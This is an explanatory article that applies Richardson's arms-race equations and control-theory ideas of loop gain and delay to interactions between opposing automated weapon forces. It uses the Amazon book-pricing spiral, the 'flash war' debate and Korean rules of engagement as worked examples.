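# Feedback models of interaction between opposing automated forces

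## Why two automated forces form a single system

An automated force is a body of weapons and sensors that selects its responses by programmed or learned rules, without a human deciding each one. Warship guns that track and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves are a familiar defensive example. When two hostile automated forces face each other, each one's actions become inputs to the other. One side's sensors detect a manoeuvre or a shot and trigger a reply, which the other side's sensors detect in turn. The two sets of rules then work as one loop, although each side designed only its own half. Feedback models describe such loops with equations taken partly from the study of arms races and partly from control engineering. Analysts can use these models to work out whether a small disturbance will die away or grow, and how strong, fast or error-prone the responses must be before it grows.

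*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes a severe crisis between two states that each believe war could break out. Both have deployed swarms of armed drones, close together. *Speed Kills* (2016), an earlier essay by Altmann and Sauer, noted that a coordinated attack by one swarm could wipe out the other within missile flight time, which is only seconds at that range. The control software on each side therefore has to evade or shoot back at the first sign of an attack, or risk losing its drones before they can respond. Then the sun glints off some surface, and one swarm's software classifies the glint as a rocket flame.

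The first swarm fires in response to the false alarm. The second swarm is now under real attack, so its software returns fire, and the first swarm's sensors detect the kind of attack that the false alarm had indicated. The only error in this sequence is one mistaken sensor reading. From the second swarm's return fire onward, every shot is a correct response to a real attack, by the standards of whoever wrote the rules.

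The scenario is a thought experiment that Altmann and Sauer wrote when, by their account, no autonomous weapons of this kind were operational, but parts of it already existed. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described some of them in a public talk, recorded in Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018). At least 30 countries had air and missile defences of a type that often includes a fully automatic mode, for attacks too fast or numerous for human operators. At the Naval Postgraduate School in California, Scharre had watched researchers fly ten small drones against ten others to learn what tactics such fights would need.

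### Why testing each side alone is not enough

Either state could test its own swarm for years without seeing the exchange the glint sets off. Altmann and Sauer write that such interactions "could not be tested or trained for beforehand". A civilian case with public numbers shows why most clearly.

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were using programs to set their prices for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on genetics. Biologist Michael Eisen came across the listing and worked out the pattern, which Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* quotes. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), the price reached $23,698,655.93 on 18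 April before profnath noticed.

If each seller had tested its program against a rival whose price stayed at $40, profnath's program would have set a price of $39.93 and bordeebook's $50.82, and both prices would have stayed there. Neither test would have revealed a problem. But when the programs responded to each other, the price was multiplied by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, in each full round. It therefore rose by 27 per cent per round and doubled roughly every three days. If bordeebook's multiplier had been below about 1.0017, the product would have been less than 1 and the price would have drifted down. Neither seller could tell from its own rule whether the price would rise or fall, because that depended on both multipliers. Defense One's *When ‘Killer Robots’ Declare War* (2015) used the spiral as a warning about autonomous weapons.

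Unlike the booksellers, who could have shared information about their algorithms, opposing armed forces will keep theirs secret, Scharre argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. An enemy who can predict how a system behaves can exploit it. Scharre also said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a military may find that its systems work very well in trials and still not know how they will interact with the enemy's.

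A military can test the pair by staging a fight between two of its own swarms or by simulating the opponent. These tests are worth doing, but their results are only as accurate as the military's guess about the opposing force.

Altmann and Sauer go further and claim that the interaction of fully autonomous swarms would be unpredictable. They are probably right about the exact course of an exchange, but its general direction may still be predictable. Someone who knew only that the product of the two pricing multipliers was greater than 1 could not have predicted the final price, but could have predicted that it would keep rising until somebody intervened. The models are meant to provide this coarser kind of prediction.

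### Feedback, gain, delay and stability

Feedback means that a system's output returns as part of its input. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in the survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that feedback can amplify or dampen what the system is doing. When two forces each answer fire with more fire, feedback amplifies the exchange. A rule that cuts a side's fire as its own rate of fire rises dampens it. Most real systems contain both kinds of feedback.

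An equilibrium is a pair of activity levels at which neither side's rules would change its activity. For example, two swarms that are not shooting are in equilibrium. The equilibrium is stable if activity returns to it after a small disturbance, such as one mistaken shot, and unstable if activity moves further away. Stability is not necessarily desirable, since two forces that trade fire at a steady rate for hours may also be in a stable equilibrium. In *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020), the economist Ron Smith similarly distinguishes stability in the equations of an arms race from strategic stability, a term that has several meanings.

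In one round trip, the first side acts, the second side replies, and that reply reaches the first side as a new stimulus. The loop gain is the factor by which one round trip multiplies a disturbance. For the booksellers it was 1.268. If two forces have a loop gain of 0.5, ten unprovoked shots by one side lead it to fire five more after the first round trip, then two or three after the next, until the exchange stops. If the gain is above 1, the response grows with each round trip.

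Delay is the time that a response takes. The booksellers' programs needed about a day for a round trip, so a person had time to notice. With the same gain of 1.268 and a round trip of one second, the disturbance would double every three seconds. After a minute it would be more than a million times its original size, if nothing ran out first. The shorter delay alone would remove the chance to intervene.

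These quantities produce three kinds of behaviour. In a damped return, the disturbance shrinks and activity settles back to the equilibrium. Oscillation typically occurs when restraint comes late. Suppose both sides cut their fire when it passes a set rate, but act on a count that is several seconds old. They keep shooting after the rate is too high and hold back after it has fallen, so the exchange swings above and below the equilibrium, and the swings may shrink or grow. In runaway, activity grows on both sides until something outside the response rules stops it, such as empty magazines, the destruction of a swarm, or a person who notices and intervenes.

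### Two loops with different clocks

Hostile states also form a slower loop, in which one side deploys a new weapon, the other deploys something to match it, and the first responds again, over years. Altmann and Sauer separate this loop from the faster one with a Cold War distinction between arms-race instability and crisis instability. The first concerns the build-up of weapons, and the second concerns the pressure to attack quickly once a confrontation has begun, before there is time to collect reliable information and weigh the options.

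Biologists have made the same distinction. Smith quotes a 1979 paper in which Richard Dawkins and John Krebs observe that foxes and rabbits race each other in two senses. A particular fox chases a particular rabbit for a few minutes, much as one submarine tries to sink one ship. Foxes as a lineage also get better at catching rabbits over generations, while rabbits get better at escaping, just as designers of submarines and ships learn from earlier failures.

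The slow loop, in which each side builds up its forces over years, shapes the fast loop, in which their automated systems respond to each other over seconds. Scharre describes an arms race in speed. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he recalls Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asking how the United States should respond if competitors hand decisions to machines and the decisions are bad but faster. If the United States speeds up as well, years of procurement will shorten each exchange of automatic responses. The fast loop can also affect the slow one, since Altmann and Sauer note that perceived danger in crises can contribute to further build-up. The models in the following sections describe the fast loop and take as given the weapons, sensors and reaction times that each side brings to the crisis.

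### "Flash war"

Writers on military AI call runaway in the fast loop a "flash war", meaning an unintended escalation between automated forces that happens too quickly for humans to intervene. The term is modelled on the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive US share prices down by nearly a tenth within minutes.

Scharre is the writer most closely associated with the term "flash war", though it is unclear whether Scharre coined it. "Flash War" is the title of a part of Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), and *A Million Mistakes a Second*, published in Foreign Policy in September 2018, warns that "a flash war would be downright disastrous". The argument is that automated forces may interact faster than people can follow and in ways that neither side foresaw, with no higher authority to stop them. The 2016 CNAS report had already made this argument, using the stock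 market as its example. Stock exchanges have a regulator to impose circuit breakers, preset rules that halt trading when prices move too fast, but the report notes that war has no arbiter to call "time out".

Some writers also apply the term "flash war" to forces that are not fully autonomous. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three US military officers, opened an article with a fictional flash war between the United States and China, a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific in which neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons. Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton argue in *Preventing a flash war*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, that a human in the decision loop may only delay escalation, because they expect commanders with minutes to decide will tend to accept the machine's recommendation. On that view, automated and supervised forces differ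 less than official policy suggests. In a feedback model, an officer who approves every recommendation adds some delay to the loop but does not change its gain.

All this is argument by analogy and establishes less than its tone sometimes implies. Trading programs interacted in ways nobody intended, so weapons programs could too. But the analogy gives no estimate of how strongly or quickly two forces would have to respond before a false alarm turned into a battle, or of how often real systems would come near that point. Altmann and Sauer themselves accept that swarms need not lead to escalation under all conditions, and that the mechanism does not operate against an adversary without such weapons.

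AI researchers now share this worry with military writers. Hammond and colleagues list "destabilising dynamics" among seven factors that can cause interactions between AI agents to fail, and give feedback loops as their first example. They cite military conflict as one possible result and expect more such problems as fast-moving agents spread. They also criticize developers for testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. They acknowledge, though, that researchers had so far studied such dynamics mostly in small, abstract games with simple systems.

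### Richardson and the people who did not stop to think

Hammond and colleagues trace the link between feedback and war to Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a British physicist and Quaker who made major contributions to the mathematics of weather and turbulence. While serving in the Friends Ambulance Unit during the First World War, Richardson began trying to put the causes of war into equations. A first version appeared in 1919, but the work reached a wide readership only in 1960, with the book *Arms and Insecurity*.

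Richardson wanted to explain how two alliances could arm against each other until they fought. Many contemporaries blamed such an arms race for the war. In his model, each side's arms rise in response to the other's, fall under the burden of its own, and shift by a constant amount that represents grievances. Smith contrasts Richardson's tradition, which uses mathematics to stop wars, with that of Frederick Lanchester, which uses it to win them. Lanchester was writing equations for the course of battles at about the same time.

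Richardson presented his equations as a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think", not as a law of politics. Smith, who quotes the remark from *Arms and Insecurity*, finds it enigmatic. It also greatly limits how well the equations describe governments, which do stop to think at least some of the time. Governments also run out of money and change ministers. Some scholars doubt that they react to rivals very much at all, and trace weapons programmes to domestic pressures. Before 1914 Britain did follow something close to a fixed reaction rule, a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, but a British government could drop that rule whenever it chose. Smith concludes that attempts to fit the equations to military spending have found only limited evidence of stable relationships.

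Most of these objections are weaker when the reacting party is a program. We know that an interceptor battery reacts to its rival because its designers built it to. Its rule is written down, and engineers can measure how strongly and quickly it responds, at least on their own side. The rule is also unlikely to change during an exchange that lasts ten seconds, whereas a model of arms budgets has to assume that national policy stays the same for years.

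A person can question a false alarm that an automated system would act on. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a first strike of only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. The alarm came from sunlight reflected off clouds, an error much like the one in Altmann and Sauer's swarm scenario. Petrov had minutes to decide, knew that the system was new, and could ask whether the attack was plausible, whereas a program with a fraction of a second to respond applies its rule.

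Richardson's equations with constant coefficients do not fit every automated force equally well. Hammond and colleagues distinguish agents with fixed strategies, for which only actions and surroundings vary, from agents that learn, whose strategies also change. The equations suit the first kind. A force that revised its own rules during an engagement would not be thinking in Petrov's sense, but constant coefficients would not describe it well.

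## Drawing the loop and calculating its gain

A feedback model starts as a drawing of two boxes, one for each force, with an arrow from each box to the other. Before putting numbers on the arrows, the analyst has to decide what counts as activity, whether time runs continuously or in rounds, and which sensors, weapons and people go inside the boxes. Each choice leaves something out, which sometimes changes the answer.

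### What to count

Richardson's x and y stand for the activity of the two sides and can represent almost any quantity. Smith mentions military spending, numbers of warships, missile accuracy and hostility. The two quantities can even be of different kinds, as when castle builders competed with makers of siege engines. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, explains that Richardson subtracted trade between the two sides from their defence budgets, so the values would be negative for countries whose trade exceeded their defence spending. Lowe and Alcock (1969), in *The Vietnam War as a Richardson Process*, replaced arms spending with total casualties.

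For automated forces, the variable should be something that one side produces, the other side's sensors detect, and the other side's rules respond to. Casualties would be a poor choice, because a program reacts only to what its sensors report, and radar does not report casualties. Weapons committed, such as drones in the air, usually meet the criteria, but a count of drones doesn't distinguish ten that are circling from ten that are diving.

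Shots per minute is a closer measure of violence, but it counts every shot equally. Daum's *South Korea fires 400 artillery shells in response to North's provocation* reports that the South fired 400 shells after the North fired 200. The South's shells fell in the sea on its own side of the maritime border. A model that counts shells would record the same doubling if the South's shells had hit a barracks.

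Alert levels show preparations that begin before anyone shoots, but they are ranks, not amounts. Going from level 2 to level 3 may mean a few phone calls, while going from 3 to 4 may mean fuelling missiles, so a coefficient of "0.8 levels per level" has no fixed meaning.

### What belongs inside the loop

A component belongs inside the loop if it affects the response while the exchange is still going on. The loop therefore includes sensors, classification software, launchers and any operator who must approve each launch. A minister who hears about the exchange an hour later is outside the loop and appears in the model only as one of the external forces that might end a runaway.

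Drawing the boundary can also show that there is no loop. If an automatic defensive gun hits only incoming shells, and the enemy's software ignores the loss of shells, an arrow leads into the gun's box but none leads out. Some advanced systems also fire automatically at the source of the shells, a feature Altmann and Sauer mention because it makes defence harder to distinguish from offence. This feature adds the missing arrow, since the enemy battery comes under fire and its software may respond.

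A continuous-time model suits forces of many small weapons that act at irregular moments, but it doesn't show who moved first or any pauses between moves. An exchange of volleys can be modeled in rounds, leaving out whatever happens within each round. *Modeling a Multipolar Arms Race* (Dresselhaus, 2022) uses rounds because governments arm in budget periods. Continuous time is a more natural starting point for interceptors that launch and land constantly.

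### Two interceptor lines

Suppose that two hostile states have each placed a line of automated launchers along their common border. The launchers send up small interceptor drones. Each side's radar counts the rival's interceptors in the air but cannot tell a defensive launch from the beginning of an attack, so the software answers launches with launches. One unit of activity is one interceptor in the air, and time runs in minutes. If x is the first side's number and y the second side's, Richardson's equations are:

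x′ = ky − ax + g

y′ = lx − by + h

Here x′ means the rate at which x is changing, in interceptors per minute, and y′ is the same for y.

The term ky is the first side's reaction. The reaction coefficient k is 0.8 per minute, so five rival interceptors in the air cause the first side to launch four of its own each minute. The second side reacts by the same rule, so l is also 0.8.

The term −ax represents restraint, which here is the software recalling interceptors. The coefficient a = 1 per minute means that each interceptor stays up for a minute on average. If all launches stopped, the number in the air would halve in about 42 seconds. The second side's coefficient b is also 1. In studies of arms budgets, the meaning of a and b is disputed. Smith gives three readings: fatigue from spending, the speed at which a country moves towards a desired level of arms, and bureaucratic inertia. For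 the interceptors, the coefficients are recall rates.

The standing term g is a patrol rate of one launch per minute regardless of what the rival does, and h is the same for the second side. In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, Richardson (1951) described g and h as feelings, positive or negative, about the treaty situation.

Richardson warned in the same article that treating large groups as deterministic is "a caricature". The interceptor example is also a caricature, because for now it assumes that both lines sense perfectly, react at once, and never lose or run out of interceptors.

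### Where activity settles

Activity stops changing when launches equal recalls on both sides. For the first side this means ax = ky + g, or x = (k/a)y + g/a. The fraction k/a is the first side's reply ratio: for every additional rival interceptor that stays up, the first side eventually keeps k/a more of its own in the air. The second side's reply ratio is l/b, because its activity settles at y = (l/b)x + h/b. Putting this expression for y into the first side's equation gives:

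x = (kl/ab)x + (bg + kh)/ab

The factor kl/ab is the loop gain, G, which is the product of the two reply ratios. Solving for x, and in the same way for y, gives the equilibrium:

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl)

For the interceptors G is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and each side rests at 1.8/0.36, or 5 units.

Following a single launch shows where the five come from. An extra interceptor stays up for a minute and causes 0.8 rival launches on average. Those cause 0.64 launches by the first side, which lead to another 0.64 × 0.64, or about 0.41, by the same side, and so on. The series 1 + 0.64 + 0.41 + … adds up to 2.78, so one unprovoked launch leads the same side to launch nearly two more interceptors before the effect dies out.

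Without a rival, each line would keep one interceptor in the air. When the two lines face each other, each keeps five in the air, and four out of every five launches are replies to the other side's. The loop is stable, but it multiplies each side's activity by five, and wear, fuel use and the chance of accidents rise with it.

The table shows how the two lines change when both states change only their reaction coefficient. The last column is for a disturbance that starts out equal on both sides.

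| k and l, per minute | Loop gain G | Resting level on each side | Size of a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 1.7 | halves in 1.2 minutes |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 5 | halves in 3.5 minutes |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 10 | halves in 6.9 minutes |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 20 | halves in 13.9 minutes |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | none | doubles in 3.5 minutes |

As G approaches 1, the resting level rises and recovery slows. Both changes are visible from outside, so a state that knew the pair's normal resting level and recovery speed could notice that the pair was close to the limit without having seen the rival's software.

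### When activity runs away

To test whether the equilibrium is stable, let X and Y be the amounts by which x and y differ from their resting values. The standing terms cancel, leaving X′ = kY − aX and Y′ = lX − bY. Every solution of these equations is a mixture of two exponential curves, and the lecture notes give their growth rates as:

½[−(a + b) ± √((a − b)² + 4kl)]

With the minus sign, the rate is always negative, so that part of the disturbance fades. With the plus sign, the rate is negative only if the square root is smaller than a + b. Squaring both gives (a − b)² + 4kl < (a + b)², which simplifies to kl < ab. This is Richardson's stability condition, which in control engineering terms means that the loop gain must be below 1. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, interpret the condition as self-restraint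 outweighing mutual fear. The expression under the root cannot be negative when both reaction coefficients are positive, so this version of the model never oscillates unless something else, such as delay, is added.

The calculation is simpler when the two sides are identical, because a shared disturbance grows at the rate k − a. With k = 0.8, the rate is −0.2 per minute, so the disturbance halves every 3.5 minutes. With k = 1.2, the rate is +0.2 per minute and the disturbance doubles in the same time.

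Suppose both lines are at rest with five interceptors each when both states install new software that raises k and l from 0.8 to 1.2. Each side has 15 in the air after three and a half minutes, 35 after seven, and 75 after ten and a half. The equilibrium formula now gives −5 interceptors, which is impossible, so the two lines have no level at which they can rest. If k and l were both exactly 1, each side's count would rise by one interceptor a minute without end.

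The start of a runaway can look like a recovery to an operator who watches only one side. Suppose the first side launches one extra interceptor under the new software. Its surplus, compared with what would have happened otherwise, falls from 1 to about 0.67 in the first minute as recalls take effect. Over the same minute, the rival's surplus rises from zero to 0.56, so the total grows by 22 per cent even though the first side's surplus shrinks by a third. The first side's surplus takes about three and a half minutes from launch to return to 1, and then it keeps growing.

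### What changes the gain

G does not depend on speed, so it would still be 1.44 if all four coefficients applied per second instead of per minute. It does not depend on the units of x and y either. If x were drones and y were radar jammers, k would be in drones per jammer and l in jammers per drone, and the units would cancel when k and l are multiplied. The same test therefore works for the asymmetric races that Smith mentions.

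G also excludes the standing terms. If both states double their patrols, the resting level doubles from 5 to 10 and the loop remains as stable as before. Richardson concluded from this that two sides can both be content, with negative g and h, and still race if they react strongly enough. He suspected that much of what each side blamed on the other's aggression was really defensiveness. In the interceptor example, investigators looking for hostile intent behind a runaway might find only two launch rules written for defence.

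For the same reason, grounding every interceptor on both lines would not help for long. Richardson wrote that "mutual disarmament without satisfaction is not permanent", because activity starts to rise again from zero at the rates g and h. If the two lines then resumed their original rules, each would be halfway back to five in three and a half minutes.

The gain depends heavily on the form of the reaction rule. In a version Richardson called rivalry, each side reacts to the gap between the rival's arms and its own. The first side's reaction becomes K(y − x), so its own activity now restrains it through both a and K. The gain is then KL/((a + K)(b + L)), which is below 1 whenever all four coefficients are positive. With K = L = 1.2, the gain of the interceptor loop drops from 1.44 to 0.30, and each side settles at one interceptor.

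Richardson rejected this version as a description of nations because arms races do occur. Software designers could still adopt it, since they choose how their systems react. It prevents a runaway only as long as both sides aim for parity. If each side aims for twice the rival's number, with the reaction 1.2(2y − x), the gain is 1.19 and the two lines run away as quickly as before.

The calculated gain can also be wrong because the system's boundary is wrong. Smith notes that three countries can form an unstable system even when every pair of them is stable. Suppose three interceptor lines face one another and each launches 0.6 interceptors per minute for every one that either rival has in the air. Any two alone would have a gain of 0.36 and settle quickly, so an analyst who modeled only two would call the border safe. With all three, each line responds to two rivals instead of one, and a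 shared disturbance grows at 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 per minute, the same rate as in the runaway pair.

### The same loop in rounds

Calculating the loop gain does not require calculus when the forces take turns. If the first side fires p shots for every shot it receives and the second side fires q, the loop gain is pq, where p replaces k/a and q replaces l/b.

The pair can be unstable even if one side always fires fewer shots than it receives. Suppose the first side fires half as many shots as it receives and the second side fires two and a half times as many. Ten shots by the first side bring 25 in reply, which it answers with 12 or 13, and these bring about 31. The fire grows by a quarter on each round trip. For the exchange to die out, the first side would have to fire fewer than 0.4 shots for each one it receives.

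In the Amazon spiral, profnath's price was always slightly below bordeebook's. Eisen's account, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, offers a sensible motive for each seller. He thought that profnath had a copy and wanted it to be the cheapest new one on the page. He guessed that bordeebook had no copy and was relying on its better customer ratings. To fill an order, bordeebook would first have to buy the book elsewhere, so its price had to cover that cost plus a margin, which would explain the factor of 1.270589.

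The product of the two factors, 1.2684, predicts the prices well. When Eisen's laboratory first saw the listing, the cheaper new copy cost $1,730,045.91. Multiplying that price by 1.2684 twice, for two rounds of repricing, gives $2.78 million, and the next day Eisen found both copies priced at nearly $2.8 million. By the end of that day, bordeebook's price had risen to $3,536,675.57.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, exactly the price its old rule would produce. Somebody had evidently intervened at profnath, but bordeebook's half of the loop was unchanged. If profnath's program had gone back to its old factor, the price would have passed $23 million again in about 51 days. Resetting the level of activity does not change the loop's gain, either on Amazon or on the border.

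In the simple exchange above, each reply replaces the side's previous fire completely. If each side instead adjusts its existing activity once per round, stability also depends on the length of the round. Suppose the two interceptor lines, with their original gain of 0.64, set their launch and recall rates once every 1.2 minutes and hold them until the next update. If one side starts with one interceptor too many and the other side with one too few, the rules correct each error at 1.8 interceptors per minute, so by the next update they have corrected it by 2.16. The side that had one too many now has 1.16 too few, and the next correction overshoots by more. The swings grow even though ab is greater than kl. In this example, the usual test holds only if rounds are shorter than about 1.1 minutes.

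### From a rule of engagement to a coefficient

Rules of engagement are orders that tell soldiers when they may use force and how much. Most are secret, but South Korean officials and newspapers have discussed their country's rules in unusual detail. Soldiers, not programs, carry them out, but some of the rules are almost numerical. Jung (2010), in *Korea to counter-fire NK artillery provocations*, reported that the South had to return two to three times the fire if the North attacked across the land border. The United Nations Command, which oversees the armistice, requires "the same weapon and the same quantity", according to Yang in *Will Every Issue Become a Dispute Over 'North Korea-Originated Response'?*. In March 2012 the South Korean defence minister told marines to respond with up to ten times the enemy's fire.

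These figures are reply ratios, and the version in rounds uses only these. The continuous model also uses the speed at which a side moves towards its required rate of fire, which is Smith's second reading of a. A battery that closes about 63 per cent of the gap in the first minute has a = 1 per minute. If its orders are to return three times the fire it receives, its target is 3y and its rate of change is 1 × (3y − x), so k is 3 per minute. In general, k is the reply ratio multiplied by a. A faster battery with the same orders therefore has a proportionally larger k and a, and the loop gain stays the same.

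A planner who knows only one side's ratio can still calculate how much the other side can fire back without starting a spiral. Against a threefold rule, the opponent has to reply with less than a third of what it receives, and against a tenfold rule, less than a tenth. If both sides follow the United Nations rule, the gain is exactly 1, so their exchange would neither grow nor fade, but any rounding up by either side would make it grow.

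Troops' responses can differ from all of these rules. In October 2010 the South answered two shots with three, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *North Korean attack on South Korea*, a ratio of 1.5. Yang describes an exchange in May 2020 in which the South answered four rounds with about thirty, a ratio of about 7.5. But the four came from a 14.5 mm gun and the thirty from light and medium machine guns, so counting rounds overstates the ratio compared with measuring the weight of fire. The South called the 14.5 mm weapon an anti-aircraft gun, while the North called it small arms. A program would need a definition of "the same weapon" before it could apply the term.

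Some orders change the structure of the loop, not only the numbers in it. In December 2010, after North Korea had shelled Yeonpyeong Island, South Korea's defence minister told front-line commanders to act first and report afterwards. This removed their superiors from the loop, whatever response ratio the commanders then chose.

Other rules cannot be reduced to one ratio. Until August 2010, South Korea's rule at sea was to send a warning by hotline and fire only if the North fired again. When the North fired nearly 120 shells towards the maritime border that month, the South sent warnings but did not shoot. Its reply ratio for that barrage was zero, so the loop gain was too, however aggressive the North's rule may have been. The government then replaced this rule with the one for the land border, which raised the ratio from zero to two or three.

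The South's rule for people who cross the land border works in steps. Xinhua's *S. Korean military fires warning shots after DPRK troops cross military demarcation* (2026) reports that troops broadcast warnings when North Korean soldiers approach the line and fire warning shots once they cross it. A constant k fits this rule badly because one more step can change the response from a broadcast to gunfire. The North's reaction was also unusual in August 2026, when several soldiers crossed, the South fired, and the soldiers went back. More activity by the South led to less by the North, which makes l negative. With k positive, kl is negative, so ab is greater than kl however strongly either side reacts.

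## Which delays destabilise the loop

In the model so far, the interceptor lines react to each other instantly, which no real system does. Radar needs several sweeps to establish a track, software needs time to classify it, and a recall order takes time to reach a drone and turn it round. The effect of these delays depends on where in the loop they fall. When the loop gain is below 1, a delay of little more than a minute before recalls can destabilise the two lines, but a delay before launches cannot, however long it is.

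At the two lines' original settings, k and l are 0.8 per minute, a and b are 1 per minute, and the loop gain is 0.64. Delay does not change the resting level of five interceptors each, because an old count of a constant number is as accurate as a new one. It matters only after something has disturbed the lines from that level.

### A late view of the rival

Suppose that each side's picture of the rival line is τ minutes old, while its count of its own interceptors is current. The equations become:

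x′(t) = ky(t − τ) − ax(t) + g

y′(t) = lx(t − τ) − by(t) + h

Fedorova (2020), in *Modeling and Research of Conflict Situations Model*, a master's thesis from Kyiv on the rivalry between the United States and China, delays the same two terms, on the ground that news of a rival's move takes time to spread and no government reacts at once. To find out whether a disturbance fades, try one that changes in proportion to e^(λt), where λ is its growth rate. The equations then require that:

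(λ + a)(λ + b) = kl × e^(−2λτ)

Fedorova derives this equation too and leaves its roots to a computer, since they are hard to find by hand. But an analyst can settle the question of stability without finding them. If the disturbance were growing or holding steady, λ would be zero or more, so the left side would be at least ab and the right side at most kl. When ab is greater than kl, the two sides can never be equal, so no such disturbance exists. (For a disturbance that swings up and down, λ is a complex number, and the same comparison works for the magnitudes of the two sides.)

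This argument does not depend on the delay τ. With a loop gain below 1, the lines are stable whether their information about each other is a second old or a day old. The delay changes when each reply comes but not how many replies there are. One unprovoked launch still leads to a total of 2.78 launches by the same side, including the first, but they are more spread out.

If kl is greater than ab, the loop is unstable whatever the delay. At λ = 0 the left side of the equation is smaller than the right. As λ rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks or stays the same, so they must meet at some positive growth rate. A longer delay only reduces that rate, as the table shows for the original lines and for the faster-reacting software, where k and l are 1.2.

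| Age of the picture of the rival | k and l = 0.8: a disturbance halves in | k and l = 1.2: a disturbance doubles in |
|---|---|---|
| current | 3.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 1 minute | 6.4 minutes | 7.4 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 19 minutes | 23 minutes |

In a runaway, each reply multiplies the disturbance by k/a, or 1.2, and takes about as long as the delay plus the minute that an interceptor stays up. With a five-minute delay, each reply takes about six minutes, so the disturbance doubles after 3.8 replies, or about 23 minutes.

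The left-hand results show that slow recovery, one of the warning signs of a pair near its limit, can also come from delay. Lines with k = 0.8 and a one-minute delay recover about as slowly as undelayed lines with k = 0.9, although their loop gain is 0.64 rather than 0.81. An outside observer could still tell them apart by the resting level, which is five interceptors for the delayed lines and ten for the undelayed ones.

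Allowing for unequal delays or for averaging over past readings makes little difference to stability. If one side is slower than the other, only the sum of the two delays matters, so delays of one second and nine seconds have the same effect on stability and growth as two delays of five seconds. Faria and Martynyuk point out that each side reacts to a long period of observation rather than a single past reading. Averaging over older readings cannot push the right side of the equation above kl, so a loop with a gain below 1 remains stable. A force that waits for a second sensor to confirm a reading before it launches therefore responds more slowly but does not destabilise the loop.

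### A late view of both sides

Hill (1978), in *A Time Lagged Arms Race Model*, delayed the restraint terms as well. According to Faria and Martynyuk, Hill, a political scientist at MIT, was perhaps the first to put a time lag into Richardson's equations. In Hill's version each side responds to the rival's arms and to its own as both stood some time ago:

x′(t) = ky(t − τ) − ax(t − τ) + g

y′(t) = lx(t − τ) − by(t − τ) + h

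This is a fair approximation for governments, since a finance ministry may plan from last year's figures for both countries. It would apply to the interceptor lines if launches and recalls both had to wait for the same slow command link.

Now the loop can become unstable even though its gain is below 1. Faria and Martynyuk proved that when ab is greater than kl, the equilibrium is stable if and only if the delay is shorter than:

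τ = π[(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / [4(ab − kl)]

For the two lines this comes to 0.87 minutes, or about 52 seconds. Hill's condition allowed a delay three times as long, about 157 seconds, which Faria and Martynyuk attribute to a minor mistake. The mistake matters in practice because, with a two-minute delay, the lines would pass Hill's test even though a swing between them would double in size every 2.3 minutes.

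When the two sides are identical, the threshold has a short derivation that also shows what the instability looks like. Any disturbance splits into a shared part u, in which both lines have the same number of interceptors too many, and an opposed part v, in which one line has too many and the other has too few by the same number. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives:

u′(t) = −(a − k)u(t − τ)

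v′(t) = −(a + k)v(t − τ)

In both equations, the correction responds to the error from τ minutes ago. The correction is weak for the shared part, at 0.2 per minute, because each side's reaction to the other cancels most of its own restraint. It is strong for the opposed part, at 1.8 per minute, because the line with too many interceptors recalls some of them and its rival also gives it less reason to launch more.

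A strong correction based on old information overshoots. Suppose the error swings regularly and the correction comes a quarter of a cycle late. When the error peaks, the correction is zero because it is based on the earlier moment when there was no error. A quarter of a cycle later, the error has reached zero, but the correction is now based on the peak, so it pushes at full strength and drives the error past zero to the other side. The swing neither grows nor fades when the correction rate multiplied by the delay equals π/2.

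For the opposed part, that limit is π/(2 × 1.8), or 0.87 minutes, which agrees with the general formula. The shared part would remain stable up to 7.9 minutes. So when the delay passes 52 seconds, the opposed part becomes unstable first. One line grows while the other shrinks, and then they reverse, with a full cycle initially taking about three and a half minutes. The total number of interceptors over the border would stay at ten, so it would not reveal the swings until they grew large enough for one line's count to hit zero. Whether the lines would then settle into a lasting cycle or break away depends on ceilings and other features that these linear equations leave out.

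Testing each line alone would also miss this. A line facing a rival whose numbers stay constant has a correction rate of a = 1 per minute, so it stays stable with a delay of up to π/2 minutes, or 94 seconds. With a delay of 70 seconds, the pair would be unstable even though each line would pass its own test.

Loop gain is also no longer a sufficient measure of safety. For identical sides, the longest tolerable delay is π/(2(a + k)), which gets shorter if either coefficient rises. Doubling the restraint coefficient to 2 per minute on both sides would cut the loop gain from 0.64 to 0.16, but it would also shorten the longest tolerable delay from 52 seconds to 34. Faria and Martynyuk leave open whether more aggressive countries "have the right to 'think slowly'" to a lesser degree. In this symmetric case, the limit is shorter for more aggressive sides, but the effect is modest. Raising k and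 l to 0.95 reduces it from 52 seconds to 48.

Corrections begin to overshoot at a much lower figure, when the strength of the response multiplied by the delay exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37. For the opposed part of a disturbance, this happens at a delay of 12 seconds. Faria and Martynyuk also mention this figure and interpret it as the point beyond which the system risks getting out of control. But with delays between 12 and 52 seconds, the lines swing past their resting level a few times and still settle.

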